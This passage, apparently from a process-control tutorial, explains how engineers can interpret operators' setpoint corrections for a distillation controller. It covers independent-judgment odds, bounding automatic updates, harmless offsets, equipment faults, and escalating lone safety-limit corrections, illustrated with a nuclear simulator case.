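The number of operators who agree matters too, provided they judge independently. Suppose raising and lowering the setpoint are equally likely to be right before any corrections are seen, and each operator chooses the right direction 60% of the time. One upward correction gives odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of raising it. If eight of ten operators correct upwards and two downwards, the odds are 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1. If all ten learned from the same trainer, the odds could be little better than those from a single correction.

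### Using the results in the controller

**If tests support a preference that operators share, engineers may change the objective.** Suppose most operators at the invented plant return to about 92.5 °C whichever setpoint the controller recommends, the sensor is accurate, and purity results support the higher temperature. Engineers can then give purity more weight in the objective. The recommendation will still respond to feed and energy prices. They should make part of the change first and check that corrections shrink by as much as the recommended setpoint rises.

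That check protects against a controller that keeps changing its recommendation in response to a habitual correction. Suppose the controller starts at 92.0 °C and adds each month's average correction to its recommendation. If the operators always add 0.5 °C to whatever they see, the recommendation will reach 95.0 °C in six months. If they want 92.5 °C, it will stop rising after one update. Every automatic update therefore needs a fixed upper and lower bound, and engineers should investigate if corrections stay the same after the recommendation moves towards them.

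**A harmless offset should not change the objective.** Before calling an offset harmless, engineers should check that purity and steam use stay within limits at the operator's usual setpoints, including at high feed. If they do, the operator can keep making the correction. The estimated offset is still useful for spotting unusual entries. A correction of +2.0 °C is routine for operator 2, but for someone who usually enters −1.0 °C it is 3.0 °C higher than normal. Shift effects and scatter would produce an upward departure that large only about once in 80 corrections, so it is a good reason to look at the column.

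**Equipment problems go to maintenance.** The analyst should mark the affected period in the correction table so that the controller does not learn a preference from it. If the repair has to wait, engineers can add 2.0 °C to the recommendation, but this offset must expire when the technician recalibrates the sensor.

**A lone correction that points to a safety limit goes to review.** The controller should never average it with other operators' corrections, because partial pooling would treat much of it as noise. In another of the nuclear simulator's scenarios, the steam generators were running dry, and crews had to start emergency cooling when the level in two of the three fell below 12%. But two of the generators had faulty gauges that never showed a level that low. Seven of ten crews acted too late. Two others acted in time only because they had caused a pressure rise that also called for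 emergency cooling. In the last crew, one operator worked out that the readings were wrong and persuaded the supervisor to act.

Operators in another crew also suspected the readings were wrong, but their supervisor disagreed, and the crew started cooling seven minutes after the generators were empty. A plant should therefore send such a correction to someone outside the crew who can check the instruments and has authority to act. If an operator has tightened a limit, the tighter value should stay in force during the review unless it creates another hazard. If the danger is real, the new limit should apply to every operator, and the controller should treat it as a hard constraint. If it is not, the reviewer should explain why to the operator and restore the documented limit.
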